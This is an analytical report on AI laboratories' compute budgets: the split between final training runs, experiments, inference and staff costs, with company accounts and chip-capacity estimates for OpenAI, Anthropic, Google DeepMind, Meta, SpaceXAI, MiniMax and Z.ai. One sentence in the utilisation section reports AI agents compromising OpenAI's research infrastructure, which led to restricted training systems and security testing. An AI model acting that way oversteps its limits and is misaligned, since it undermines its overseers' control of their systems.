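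MiniMax's share depends mainly on one product, the video generator Hailuo 02. MiniMax didn't release enough information to determine its training compute, so Denain and Wu gave it a median cost of $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. They say this is about 40% of what the company spent on final runs, though it is nearer half by their other figures. They defend the estimate on the grounds that Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025 and that companies tend to spend more on training their commercially important models. This is a reasonable sanity check but weak evidence for the cost of a particular run.

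Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This is a lower bound for MiniMax's other models, because the calculation excludes Hailuo's final runs but still counts the experiments behind Hailuo in the total. Adding Hailuo 02 back at the low and high ends of its range would give roughly 16% and 48%. Even at 48%, slightly more than half of the money would go to other work.

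The 6.4% to 23.5% interval extends about a factor of two in each direction, as one would expect if price and utilisation were the main unknowns. A similar factor would put Z.ai's share between about 6% and 25%. With ranges this wide, the difference between OpenAI's 9.6% and Z.ai's 12.3% is not meaningful, and MiniMax's higher share may mostly reflect the cost of Hailuo 02.

Z.ai's $216 million is also incomplete. It covers fees to outside computing services, but the company owns and leases some equipment too, and its prospectus doesn't separate what it spent on owned hardware for research. Z.ai's disclosures suggest that most of its development ran on outside services, so the missing amount is probably modest. If it were $40 million, the final runs' share would fall from 12.3% to about 10%.

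Denain and Wu's totals are hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's separate breakdown of company spending. The breakdown lists $142 million, taken from MiniMax's prospectus, as the company's R&D compute spending for the first nine months of 2025. Denain and Wu have $141 million for those nine months plus the previous quarter, which would make spending in that quarter slightly negative. For Z.ai, the breakdown lists $183 million for the first half of 2025 alone. That leaves only $33 million of Denain and Wu's total for the second half of 2024, so spending would have had to rise more than fivefold from one half-year to the next. The two analyses may use different lines of the prospectuses, or one may have the wrong period. If MiniMax spent $142 million in nine months and kept the same pace in the previous quarter, final runs would make up about 17% of its R&D compute spending instead of 22.6%.

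### How far the OpenAI figure could be wrong

OpenAI's investor documents were partly a forecast, since they covered all of 2024 but the company shared them in September. Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share* published leaked figures in which the last quarter made up 39% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on inference at Microsoft's cloud. If development spending grew about as fast as inference spending, a large part of the $5 billion was still a projection when journalists saw it.

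The leaked figures raise a more serious question about inference, because Zitron's total for 2024 is $3.77 billion, about twice the $1.8 billion that Epoch AI used. Epoch AI checked its estimate against OpenAI's revenue of $3.7 billion and noted that this would leave a plausible margin of about 50%. Zitron's total would exceed the revenue. According to Briefly's *OpenAI has spent $12B on inference with Microsoft*, a Microsoft spokesperson told the Financial Times that the leaked numbers "aren't quite right" but gave no details.

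The figure in OpenAI's audited accounts falls between the two. Its cost of revenue, which includes running models for paying customers, was $2.65 billion in 2024. If the leaked figure of $3.77 billion is right, some of it must appear elsewhere in the accounts. OpenAI may have put inference for free users under sales and marketing, where it recorded part of its Microsoft bill in 2025. Or some of the inference may have been for research, such as generating training data. That part would belong in development compute, and counting it as a cost of serving customers would understate research effort.

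If all $3.77 billion instead went to customers and OpenAI's total compute bill was still $6.8 billion, development compute would be about $3 billion, and final runs would be 16% of it. The share gets close to half only under several unfavourable assumptions combined: the lower total of $5.8 billion, all of the leaked inference spending going to customers, and GPT-4.5 costing $900 million. Final runs would then take about 49% of development spending, so experiments and other work would still cost more than final runs, but only slightly more.

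The $1.8 billion presumably excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its cloud service and in products such as Copilot, its AI assistant. Epoch AI thinks this cost was significant but probably smaller than OpenAI's own inference bill, because OpenAI's products brought in more revenue. Including it would raise the amount spent on serving OpenAI's models to customers, but would not change development compute or the share that went to final runs.

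The estimate also mixes two sets of prices, which adds a subtler error. Epoch AI values GPT-4.5's chips at market rents, while the $5 billion reflects what OpenAI paid Microsoft. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI paid for most of its training with credits that Microsoft had granted as part of its investment, so OpenAI may not have paid the market price. If Microsoft charged OpenAI $1.50 per chip-hour, final runs would be about 7% of development compute, and if it charged $3.00, they would be about 14%.

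These percentages are all shares of dollars, and final runs would take a larger share of the operations. If the rest of OpenAI's development work achieved half the utilisation of its final runs, the 9.6% of spending that went to final runs would have bought about 17.5% of the operations. Dollars are arguably the better measure of research effort here, because a chip that sits idle while a researcher fixes a bug is still part of the cost of the research.

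### Would other laboratories look the same?

Three companies are too few to establish a general ratio, and two of them spent less than a twentieth as much on development as OpenAI did. Denain and Wu used the comparison to examine catch-up growth, the idea that a company behind the leaders can skip many experiments by learning which methods worked for the leaders. Such a company should use a larger share of its development compute for final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu conclude that the evidence is too weak to decide.

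The share can also change quickly within one company. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's total spending on development compute was rising. Epoch AI argues that this was because new post-training methods could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a laboratory could cut pre-training from $200 million to $20 million while still spending $2 million on post-training. Developing these methods took many experiments, so the final run took less compute partly because OpenAI did more research.

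Using the size of final training runs to measure research effort would have suggested that OpenAI reduced its effort with GPT-5. GPT-5 is also a reason not to apply the 9.6% figure to later years. Epoch AI still cited its 2024 estimate in September 2026 as evidence that most development compute goes to experiments, because few companies publish anything better. Denain and Wu expect the next useful disclosures to come from the stock-market listings of OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic.

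## How much of a laboratory's budget goes to research, and how much to serving customers?

By the best available estimates, development took about half of OpenAI's computing budget in 2025 and about 60% of Anthropic's. Most of the rest went to running models for customers. Computing was about half of OpenAI's total spending that year, so development compute was roughly a quarter of the total.

### What the research and development line contains

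Companies usually sort their running costs by purpose. Cost of revenue covers delivering what they sell, which for an AI laboratory is mostly the chips that run its models for paying customers. Marketing and administration have their own lines. Research and development covers creating and improving products. At a laboratory, most of it goes to pay and stock awards for researchers and engineers, and to development compute, including final training runs.

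R&D in company accounts covers more than research effort. An engineer who adds a calendar to a chatbot usually counts as R&D staff in the accounts, but Chan and colleagues would not count that engineer as an AI researcher.

R&D expense also rises when pay does, even if the amount of research stays the same. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, put Anthropic's staff costs at more than $100,000 per person per month, or at least $1.2 billion a year for a thousand people.

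Stock awards can inflate the expense even faster. A company values them at the share price when it grants them, then spreads the cost over the years the employee must stay to receive the shares. According to Sacra's profile *Anthropic*, investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026. If Anthropic had issued no new shares in between, a grant of the same number of shares would have cost almost 16 times as much at the later date. Anthropic presumably grants fewer shares to each new employee as the price rises, so the actual increase was probably much smaller.

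When a laboratory reports its computing costs depends on whether it rents or owns its chips. US accounting rules require companies to report most research costs in the period when they do the work, so a laboratory that rents chips reports roughly what it used that year. A company that owns its chips reports depreciation instead.

At Alphabet and Meta, the same line is a poor measure of AI spending alone. Alphabet's R&D expense covers Google DeepMind but also engineers who work on Search, Android and self-driving cars, and Meta's includes work on its social networks and headsets. Suppose a company like this spends $50 billion a year on R&D, including $10 billion on AI models. If it doubles its AI spending and changes nothing else, its published R&D expense rises by only 20%. It would rise by the same amount if the company spent the extra $10 billion on headsets instead.

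### Anthropic's accounts for 2026

Anthropic's accounts are much easier to interpret because the company sells little besides AI and rents most of its chips. It filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, ahead of a planned stock-market listing, and added third-quarter results in an amendment on November 2.

Anthropic reported compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion and revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra puts the same expense at $9.863 billion for the third quarter alone. The other figures in the table come from combining these with the revenue, operating results and growth rates Anthropic disclosed.

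| 2026 | Revenue | Operating expenses | Compute and infrastructure | Compute's share of expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | $3.4 billion | 53% |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $10.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 53% |
| First half | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion | $8.9 billion | 53% |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | $9.9 billion | 56% |

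Anthropic's R&D expense was $9.74 billion in the first half, according to the trade publication R&D World. That was more than Merck, Eli Lilly or any of the other five drug companies in R&D World's comparison spent on continuing research.

The $9.74 billion and the $8.945 billion for compute shouldn't be added together, because both include development compute. The first figure classifies spending by purpose, and the second by what Anthropic bought. Their sum is $18.7 billion, which exceeds the company's operating expenses of $17.0 billion.

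The size of that overlap is the most useful number for measuring research effort. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the first-half compute bill went to R&D and that less than a third was estimated to have served customers. A third of the bill would be just under $3.0 billion. If the rest went to development, Anthropic spent at least $6.0 billion on development compute in six months, or at least 61% of its R&D expense. That would leave at most $3.8 billion of the R&D expense for pay, stock awards and other research costs.

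The remaining $7.2 billion of operating expenses was not R&D. At most $3.0 billion of this was compute for customers. The rest, at least $4.2 billion, must have gone to expenses such as marketing, administration and the fees that cloud companies take for selling Anthropic's model Claude.

These amounts are less certain than the totals they come from, because the total compute bill is a line in the company's accounts, while the customers' share is an estimate. Some compute may also have served neither customers nor research, such as when an Anthropic salesperson uses Claude to draft emails.

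### Why third-quarter spending jumped

Anthropic's compute expense rose 77% between the second and third quarters, while its revenue rose 47%. The company's explanation suggests that the jump in compute expense reflects higher prices rather than a surge in research. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute came under short-term commitments and cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts.

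Anthropic didn't disclose how much more this capacity cost than it would have under long-term contracts. If the premium was 50%, the same capacity would have cost $3.3 billion under those contracts, and the quarter's whole bill would have been $8.2 billion instead of $9.9 billion. If none of the second quarter's compute carried this premium, the increase would have been 47% at constant prices, compared with 77% at the prices Anthropic paid. If some of it did, the increase at constant prices was between 47% and 77%.

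The company also buys short-term capacity when demand is high, so some of the additional compute probably went to customers. Without a separate split for the third quarter, we can't tell how much of the 77% increase came from higher prices, more customers or more research.

Operating expenses are an even worse guide for that quarter because they included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations, as Nolan reported. These charges were more than a tenth of the total and did not pay for research.

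### Testing an estimate based on leaks

Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, the best public breakdown of its spending was Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, which relied on reporting by The Information. In December 2025, Anthropic was projecting revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, which implies expenses of $9.7 billion. The Information also reported that the company spent $4.1 billion on training models, which Epoch AI treated as development compute.

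The estimate for serving customers was less direct. The Information reported a gross margin of 40%, so the cost of revenue was 60% of sales, or $2.7 billion. Epoch AI assumed that all of this was inference compute. The remaining $2.9 billion of spending covered staff and all other costs.

According to the prospectus, Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.585 billion, so the leaked projection was about 2% too low.

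The estimates for Anthropic's training and inference add up to $6.8 billion of compute spending in 2025. Anthropic reported $4.381 billion for the first nine months, which would leave about $2.4 billion for the last quarter. Spending in the first quarter of 2026 was about $3.4 billion. If spending grew at a constant rate from the start of 2025 to that quarter, it grew about 34% a quarter and was about $2.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The total for the year would then be $6.9 billion, within 2% of the estimate.

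This is a good result for the total, but it doesn't test how Epoch AI divided the money. If cost of revenue included customer support staff or payments to cloud companies, less than $2.7 billion went to inference. The $4.1 billion for training may also leave out some research use, such as staff running Claude to write code. Either error could leave the total almost unchanged if another error offset it.

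The customers' share for 2026 gives some further support, because it is compatible with Epoch AI's split for 2025. That split implies that Anthropic spent 60 cents on serving compute for each dollar of revenue in 2025. The estimate that serving customers took less than a third of compute expense in the first half of 2026 implies less than 18 cents. Anthropic's total compute expense per dollar of revenue fell almost as steeply, from $1.72 in the first nine months of 2025 to 55 cents in the first half of 2026.

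The test was also easy, because the reports about Anthropic appeared in December, when the year was nearly over, while OpenAI's 2024 documents dated from September. The close match for Anthropic is therefore only modest evidence that the OpenAI estimate is right.

### OpenAI's reported accounts for 2025

OpenAI hasn't published its accounts, but Zitron obtained the audited 2025 statements and the Financial Times verified them. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion, and its net loss was $60.4 billion.

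OpenAI's net loss is a poor measure of its research spending. It is about $40 billion larger than the operating loss, mostly because the convertible financial instruments held by investors rose in value. Accounting rules treat that rise as a loss for the company, although it involves no spending on chips or staff.

Close to half of the $34 billion, or about $17 billion, went to Microsoft, which is both OpenAI's largest supplier of compute and one of its investors. Epoch AI cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that compute spending would triple between 2025 and 2026 to reach $50 billion, which also implies about $17 billion for 2025. The two estimates match partly by luck, because OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue as well as buying compute, and it rents some chips from other companies.

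If OpenAI split its compute spending evenly between development and customers, development compute cost about $8.5 billion, or 25% of the company's total costs. Using total costs to measure research effort would therefore overstate development compute fourfold. It would overstate total research spending by less, because that also includes researchers' pay and stock awards.

OpenAI's accounts divide spending by purpose, but they don't fully separate serving customers from research. The part of the Microsoft bill listed under sales and marketing may cover answers to free users. If it does, subtracting only the cost of revenue from the compute bill and calling the remainder research would count those answers as research.

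### Two smaller companies

The stock-market filings of MiniMax and Z.ai are more detailed than the leaked figures for either American company. The table below gives Epoch AI's breakdown in millions of dollars, with each item's share of total expenses in brackets. It includes stock awards but not financing costs.

| | Anthropic, 2025 (from leaks) | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
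|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Development compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Compute for customers | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), including other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other costs | included with staff | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |

Development took 79% of MiniMax's compute spending and 95% of Z.ai's, compared with 60% of Anthropic's. The obvious reason is that the Chinese companies had far fewer customers for their size. MiniMax spent almost six dollars for every dollar it earned, and Z.ai spent more than eleven. As such companies gain customers, development's share of their compute spending should fall even if they don't cut development.

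Publishing models also keeps the cost of serving customers low, because when customers download an open model and run it on their own hardware, the inference doesn't appear in the developer's accounts.

A laboratory can spend a high share of its budget on development and still have a small research effort. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. This is consistent with the expense tables. If MiniMax and Z.ai had kept spending at the same rate all year, their compute bills would have totalled about $620 million, roughly an eleventh of Anthropic's.

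### Sales through cloud companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell access to their models through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, but they have accounted for these sales differently. Anthropic records the full value of the sale as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Epoch AI found that Anthropic also pays for the compute behind these sales, whereas before 2026 OpenAI booked 20% of the revenue and paid for none of the compute.

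Differences in how laboratories account for cloud sales make the development share of compute hard to compare. Two identical laboratories might each use $60 of compute for development, $30 for their own apps and $30 for sales through cloud companies. If one accounts for its cloud sales as Anthropic does, its compute bill is $120 and development is 50% of it. If the other uses OpenAI's older method, its bill is $90 and development is 67% of it. Comparing development spending in dollars avoids the problem, because it is $60 under either method.

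### When growth in customers looks like growth in research

Once a laboratory has a successful product, its compute bill can grow much faster than its research. OpenAI's compute bill rose from about $7 billion in 2024 to about $17 billion in 2025, while the share spent on development fell from about 70% to about half.

| OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute bill | $7 billion | $17 billion | 2.4 times |
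| Development share | 70% | 50% | n/a |
| Development compute | $4.9 billion | $8.5 billion | 1.7 times |
| Compute for customers | $2.1 billion | $8.5 billion | 4.0 times |

Development accounted for $3.6 billion of the extra $10 billion. If models improved at a steady pace over the two years, research productivity would have fallen by 59% measured against total spending, but by 42% measured against development spending. Part of the 59% fall would therefore reflect the cost of serving more users.

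The size of this gap depends on the shares, which are rough. A development share of 45% in 2025 would mean that development spending grew about 1.6 times, and a share of 55% would mean 1.9 times, both still well below 2.4.

A larger error in the 2024 figures could reverse the result. If OpenAI spent $3.77 billion on serving customers that year, as one reading of Zitron's leaked documents suggests, development accounted for only about $3 billion of its $6.8 billion compute bill. Development spending would have grown 2.8 times by 2025, while the whole bill grew 2.5 times. This reading uses the lowest plausible figure for development in 2024 and leaves the 2025 figure unchanged, so it is probably too extreme. Still, the conclusion depends on knowing the split in both years.

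The share of Anthropic's compute spending that goes to development may have risen, while OpenAI's fell. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent on compute at an annual rate of $17.9 billion, 2.6 times Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. If at least two-thirds of that went to development, Anthropic was spending at least $11.9 billion a year on development compute, at least 2.9 times the 2025 figure. Revenue was growing even faster, but each dollar of it required much less compute than before. The two development shares come from different sources, so the difference between 2.6 and 2.9 may not be real. Still, total compute spending does not necessarily exaggerate the growth of research.

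Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year. Both trends combine spending on research with spending on serving customers, so research spending may be growing at a different rate. If OpenAI spends $50 billion on compute in 2026 and still devotes half of it to development, its development spending will grow 2.9-fold this year, but only 2.1-fold if the development share falls to 35%.

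### Inference that serves research

Treating training as research and inference as sales can understate research spending, because laboratories now run a great deal of inference for research.

Reinforcement learning is the clearest case of training that includes inference, because the model has to generate attempts at each task. Generating a token takes about two operations per connection and training on it takes about six, so if the laboratory trains on every attempt, inference accounts for about a quarter of the operations.

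Generating attempts usually accounts for a larger share of the cost than of the computation, because chips run less efficiently when they generate text. If their utilisation is a third of what it is in training, generating the attempts takes as much chip time as learning from them. If the laboratory also discards three attempts out of four and trains only on the rest, generation takes 80% of the chip time. On an engineer's dashboard, such a run could look like serving customers, with a small amount of training.

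Researchers also use inference to generate synthetic data and to evaluate new models, running each one through thousands of test questions to see whether a change helped.

Leaving out inference for research can hide growth in research. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion on compute: $5 billion on training, $1 billion on inference for research and $4 billion on inference for customers. A year later it spends $8 billion on training, $5 billion on inference for research and $7 billion on inference for customers. Training has grown 1.6 times, but total research compute has grown from $6 billion to $13 billion, or about 2.2 times. That is faster than the laboratory's total compute spending, which has doubled.

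Company accounts should be free of this error, because a careful accountant would record the cost of reinforcement learning under R&D. Outsiders who work from leaked cloud bills are more likely to make it, because a bill may list a charge as inference without showing whether a customer or a training run used the chips.

The laboratories' own staff are another fast-growing source of demand. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that would come to $600,000 a year, about half the cost of an average Anthropic employee on Hale's figure of more than $100,000 a month.

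Anthropic's researchers also rely heavily on the company's models. *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams, in which the median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as without any AI. These estimates are subjective, but researchers who believe them have good reason to use a lot of inference.

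Running the model costs OpenAI less than the list price customers pay. If computing costs were 60% of the price, as Epoch AI assumed for Anthropic in 2025, the researcher's $2,400 of usage would cost OpenAI $1,440. When OpenAI is short of chips, list price may still be the better measure of what it gives up, because it could have sold the same capacity to customers. The median probably also understates average usage, because a few people who run many agents at once can use far more than a typical colleague.

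It isn't obvious whether spending on AI agents for research should count as compute or as labour. An agent that writes and debugs code does work that a human researcher would otherwise do, so its cost resembles a wage. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) groups AI research labour with human labour and reserves the term R&D compute for the computing power that tests ideas. A laboratory's accounts are unlikely to separate the two, since both appear on the same bill for chips. As researchers hand more work to agents, compute's share of R&D expense will rise even if the laboratory runs no more experiments.

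For now, agents are a fairly small part of development spending. At $600,000 each, a thousand researchers would use $600 million of AI a year at list prices. If half of OpenAI's planned $50 billion for 2026 goes to development, that $600 million would be 2.4% of the development budget. But the share could change quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month. Five more doublings would bring the cost for a thousand researchers to about $19 billion a year, so either the growth will slow soon or agents will take up much of the company's development budget.

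## How much computing power is available for experiments?

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had roughly 780,000 H100-equivalents for experiments and related work, about 45% of its total capacity. Outsiders can estimate the total capacity of the other leading laboratories but mostly have to guess how much of it researchers get.

### Why dollars and chips give different answers

The price of computing keeps changing, so spending can be a poor guide to how much computing researchers have. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. At that rate, a laboratory that spent the same amount on chips every year would buy 2.2 times as much computing power in the third year as in the first. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, the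 generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100.

Rents can also rise. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% that year, so a fixed rental budget bought 23% less. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips from October 2026. If these are Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, Google will pay about $4.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent. In August 2025, three-year contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60 an hour.

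OpenAI's computing capacity grew faster than its spending on it. Its cloud bill grew about 2.4-fold between 2024 and 2025, or 2.8-fold using the lower estimate of the 2024 bill. Its average capacity grew about 4.2-fold, assuming that capacity grew at a steady rate within each year.

Laboratories also pay different prices for computing at the same time. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and pays no cloud company a profit margin on them. Epoch AI thinks Google's cost is below $1 an hour per H100-equivalent, less than half of what a cloud customer pays for Nvidia chips. A billion dollars therefore probably buys a good deal more research computing at Google DeepMind than at OpenAI.

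### What an H100-equivalent measures

Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak arithmetic speed by an H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. It uses the speed for 8-bit arithmetic, which stores each number in eight binary digits and is faster but less precise than 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 can do 1.979×10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. Amazon's Trainium2 can do about 1.299×10¹⁵, so it counts as 0.66 of an H100, while Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3.

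Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the H100 as its reference chip because the H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It also states that large laboratories now commonly use 8-bit arithmetic for both training and inference. For a chip that can't do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses the chip's 16-bit speed, according to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026).

H100-equivalents are based on a chip's rated computing speed and leave out how fast it can move data. That matters most when a model generates text, because the chip spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory. Epoch AI found that the industry's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of text generation, so H100-equivalents may understate how quickly laboratories' capacity for reinforcement learning experiments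 has grown.

### The five largest laboratories

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the computing power that five laboratories were using at the end of 2025. The estimates combine research, training and inference. The 2024 figures, except OpenAI's, come from Epoch AI's methodology page.

| Laboratory | End of 2024 (H100-equivalents) | End of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range for 2025 |
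|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The central estimates add up to about 1.5 million for 2024 and 6.1 million for 2025, a 4.2-fold increase. The growth rates for individual companies are less reliable. Anthropic's is the highest, at 5.7-fold, but its 2024 figure is estimated from spending and its 2025 figure from electrical power.

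Of the five, only OpenAI has directly disclosed its capacity over several years. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) gives the capacity in gigawatts, and Epoch AI worked out how many chips that much power would run.

| End of year | Power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | 386,000 | 643 |
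| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1,743,000 | 917 |

Power rose 9.5-fold over the two years. Computing capacity rose faster, about 17-fold, because newer chips do more arithmetic for the same electricity. OpenAI seems to have rounded to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, so the starting figure of 0.2 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, and power could have grown anywhere from about 7-fold to 13-fold. Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, presented the series to show that revenue rises with computing capacity, which is also a reason not to read it as growth in research.

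Epoch AI based its estimate for Anthropic on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. Because a competitor's estimate is weak evidence, Epoch AI used a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It assumed that about half of the power went to Trainium2 chips, which deliver 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia chips and TPUs, which deliver about 977. The split has little effect on the total, which falls only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100-equivalents when the Trainium2 share rises from 20% to 80%.

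Evidence from data centres supports a total of this size. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's campus in Indiana, widely reported to have been built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100-equivalents. A site in Mississippi, which Anthropic probably also uses, held about 200,000 more. Anthropic also rents many other chips from Amazon and Google.

Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, although the company had nearly three-quarters as much power at the end of the year, according to the memo. Much of Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year, and Amazon's and Google's chips are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's. The memo's estimate may also be too high.

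SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because nearly all of its chips were at two sites near Memphis, which SpaceX described in its stock-market filings. The first site had about 276,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 278,000, with perhaps 60,000 elsewhere. The main uncertainty is whether a second batch of chips at the newer site was running by December. Epoch AI's methodology page gives a slightly higher total of 635,000.

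### Why the ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are so wide

Epoch AI has reasonable estimates of how many chips Google and Meta own, but it knows much less about how each company divides them between its AI laboratory and everything else.

| Central estimates, end of 2025 | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips owned (H100-equivalents) | 4.98 million | 2.31 million |
| Chips installed and running | 3.42 million | 1.72 million |
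| AI laboratory's share of running chips | 46% | 52% |
| 90% range for that share | 32% to 67% | 33% to 81% |

Google said that about half of its machine-learning computing went to its cloud division. DeepMind's share can't be calculated from that alone, because the cloud division both rents chips to outsiders and runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind's work accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which gives the table's figure of 46% of the total.

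Other evidence suggests that DeepMind's share could be higher. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, put DeepMind's training and research alone at about 40% of Google's computing, or nearly 1.4 million H100-equivalents. That is hard to reconcile with Google's statement, because adding the computing for consumer products would leave little for advertising, search and other internal uses. Alphabet's accounts suggest a lower number. The company spent $16.76 billion in 2025 on an accounting line that is mostly shared AI research. If half of that paid for computing at Google's low costs, DeepMind had over 1 million H100-equivalents for research and development. Epoch AI suspects that this estimate is also a little high, but DeepMind may well have had more development compute than OpenAI.

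Meta has a similar problem, but its competing use is the recommendation systems that choose posts and advertisements. Industry analysts said on a podcast in mid-2025 that these systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's chips. Soon afterwards Meta hired heavily for its AI laboratory and promised it far more computing power, so the share may have changed during the year. Epoch AI calls its range rough. It also added a small allowance of about 91,000 H100-equivalents for chips that Meta may have been renting.

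Better data alone wouldn't settle how much computing power goes to frontier research, because nobody has a firm rule for deciding which chips to count. For example, a technique that DeepMind develops for Gemini may also improve Google's advertising models.

### How hard the chips work

All of these estimates measure capacity, and Epoch AI doesn't model how much of it the laboratories use. Even a busy chip rarely runs close to its peak speed, because it has to wait for data from memory or other chips.

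Chips can run far below their peak speed. The Information reported, citing an internal memo, that xAI was getting about 11% of peak arithmetic speed from around 500,000 Nvidia chips. That is below the 15% to 35% that Denain and Wu assumed for pre-training at MiniMax and Z.ai. At 10% of peak speed, OpenAI's 780,000 H100-equivalents would do as much arithmetic as 260,000 at 30%.

Measurements from smaller clusters support the idea that experiments waste more capacity. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster that one team used to develop a language model. Training jobs on 17 to 32 servers had a median utilisation of 98.4%, whereas small jobs spent most of their time at low utilisation. This kind of utilisation normally records whether a chip is working at all, so it isn't comparable with xAI's 11%. Small jobs were the most common, but large ones used most of the chip time, so less of the cluster's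 capacity was wasted than the number of small jobs would suggest.

*Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) found even lower use on a university research cluster with 319 chips, where half of all jobs kept the chips' processing cores less than 5% busy on average. A company paying billions of dollars for computing has much stronger reasons to keep its chips busy, so this figure is probably a poor guide to OpenAI's use. But it does show that use can fall far below capacity when many people run small experiments.

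Chips assigned to research may also be used for something other than developing better models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company restricted its training systems in July after AI agents compromised its research infrastructure. For more than two weeks, most of the chips running reinforcement learning experiments on Astra, OpenAI's most capable class of models, were used to test safety and security improvements.

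### Should we count computation or experiments?

More computing power doesn't necessarily let researchers test more ideas, because the experiments may have to get bigger too. OpenAI's 780,000 H100-equivalents could provide enough chip time for about 37 training runs a year as large as GPT-4.5's, if they were used for nothing else. The number ranges from 17 to 79, depending on the estimates used for GPT-4.5's chips and training time. Each run would take about four months, so OpenAI could do only about three successive rounds a year, each informed by the results of the last.

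Suppose a laboratory's computing power grows fourfold every year, as OpenAI's roughly has, while the computing used in the largest training runs grows fivefold, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the trend since 2020. If $C$ is the computing available in a year and $F$ is the computing the largest run needs, the laboratory can run $C/F$ frontier-scale experiments that year. That number falls by a fifth each year.

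| Year | Laboratory's computing | Size of the largest run | Affordable frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 80 |
| 2 | 16 | 25 | 64 |
| 3 | 64 | 125 | 51 |

After three years the laboratory has 64 times as much computing power but can run about half as many experiments at the largest scale. The number it can run at any fixed fraction of the largest run, such as 1%, also falls by about half. It can run 64 times as many experiments of a fixed absolute size.

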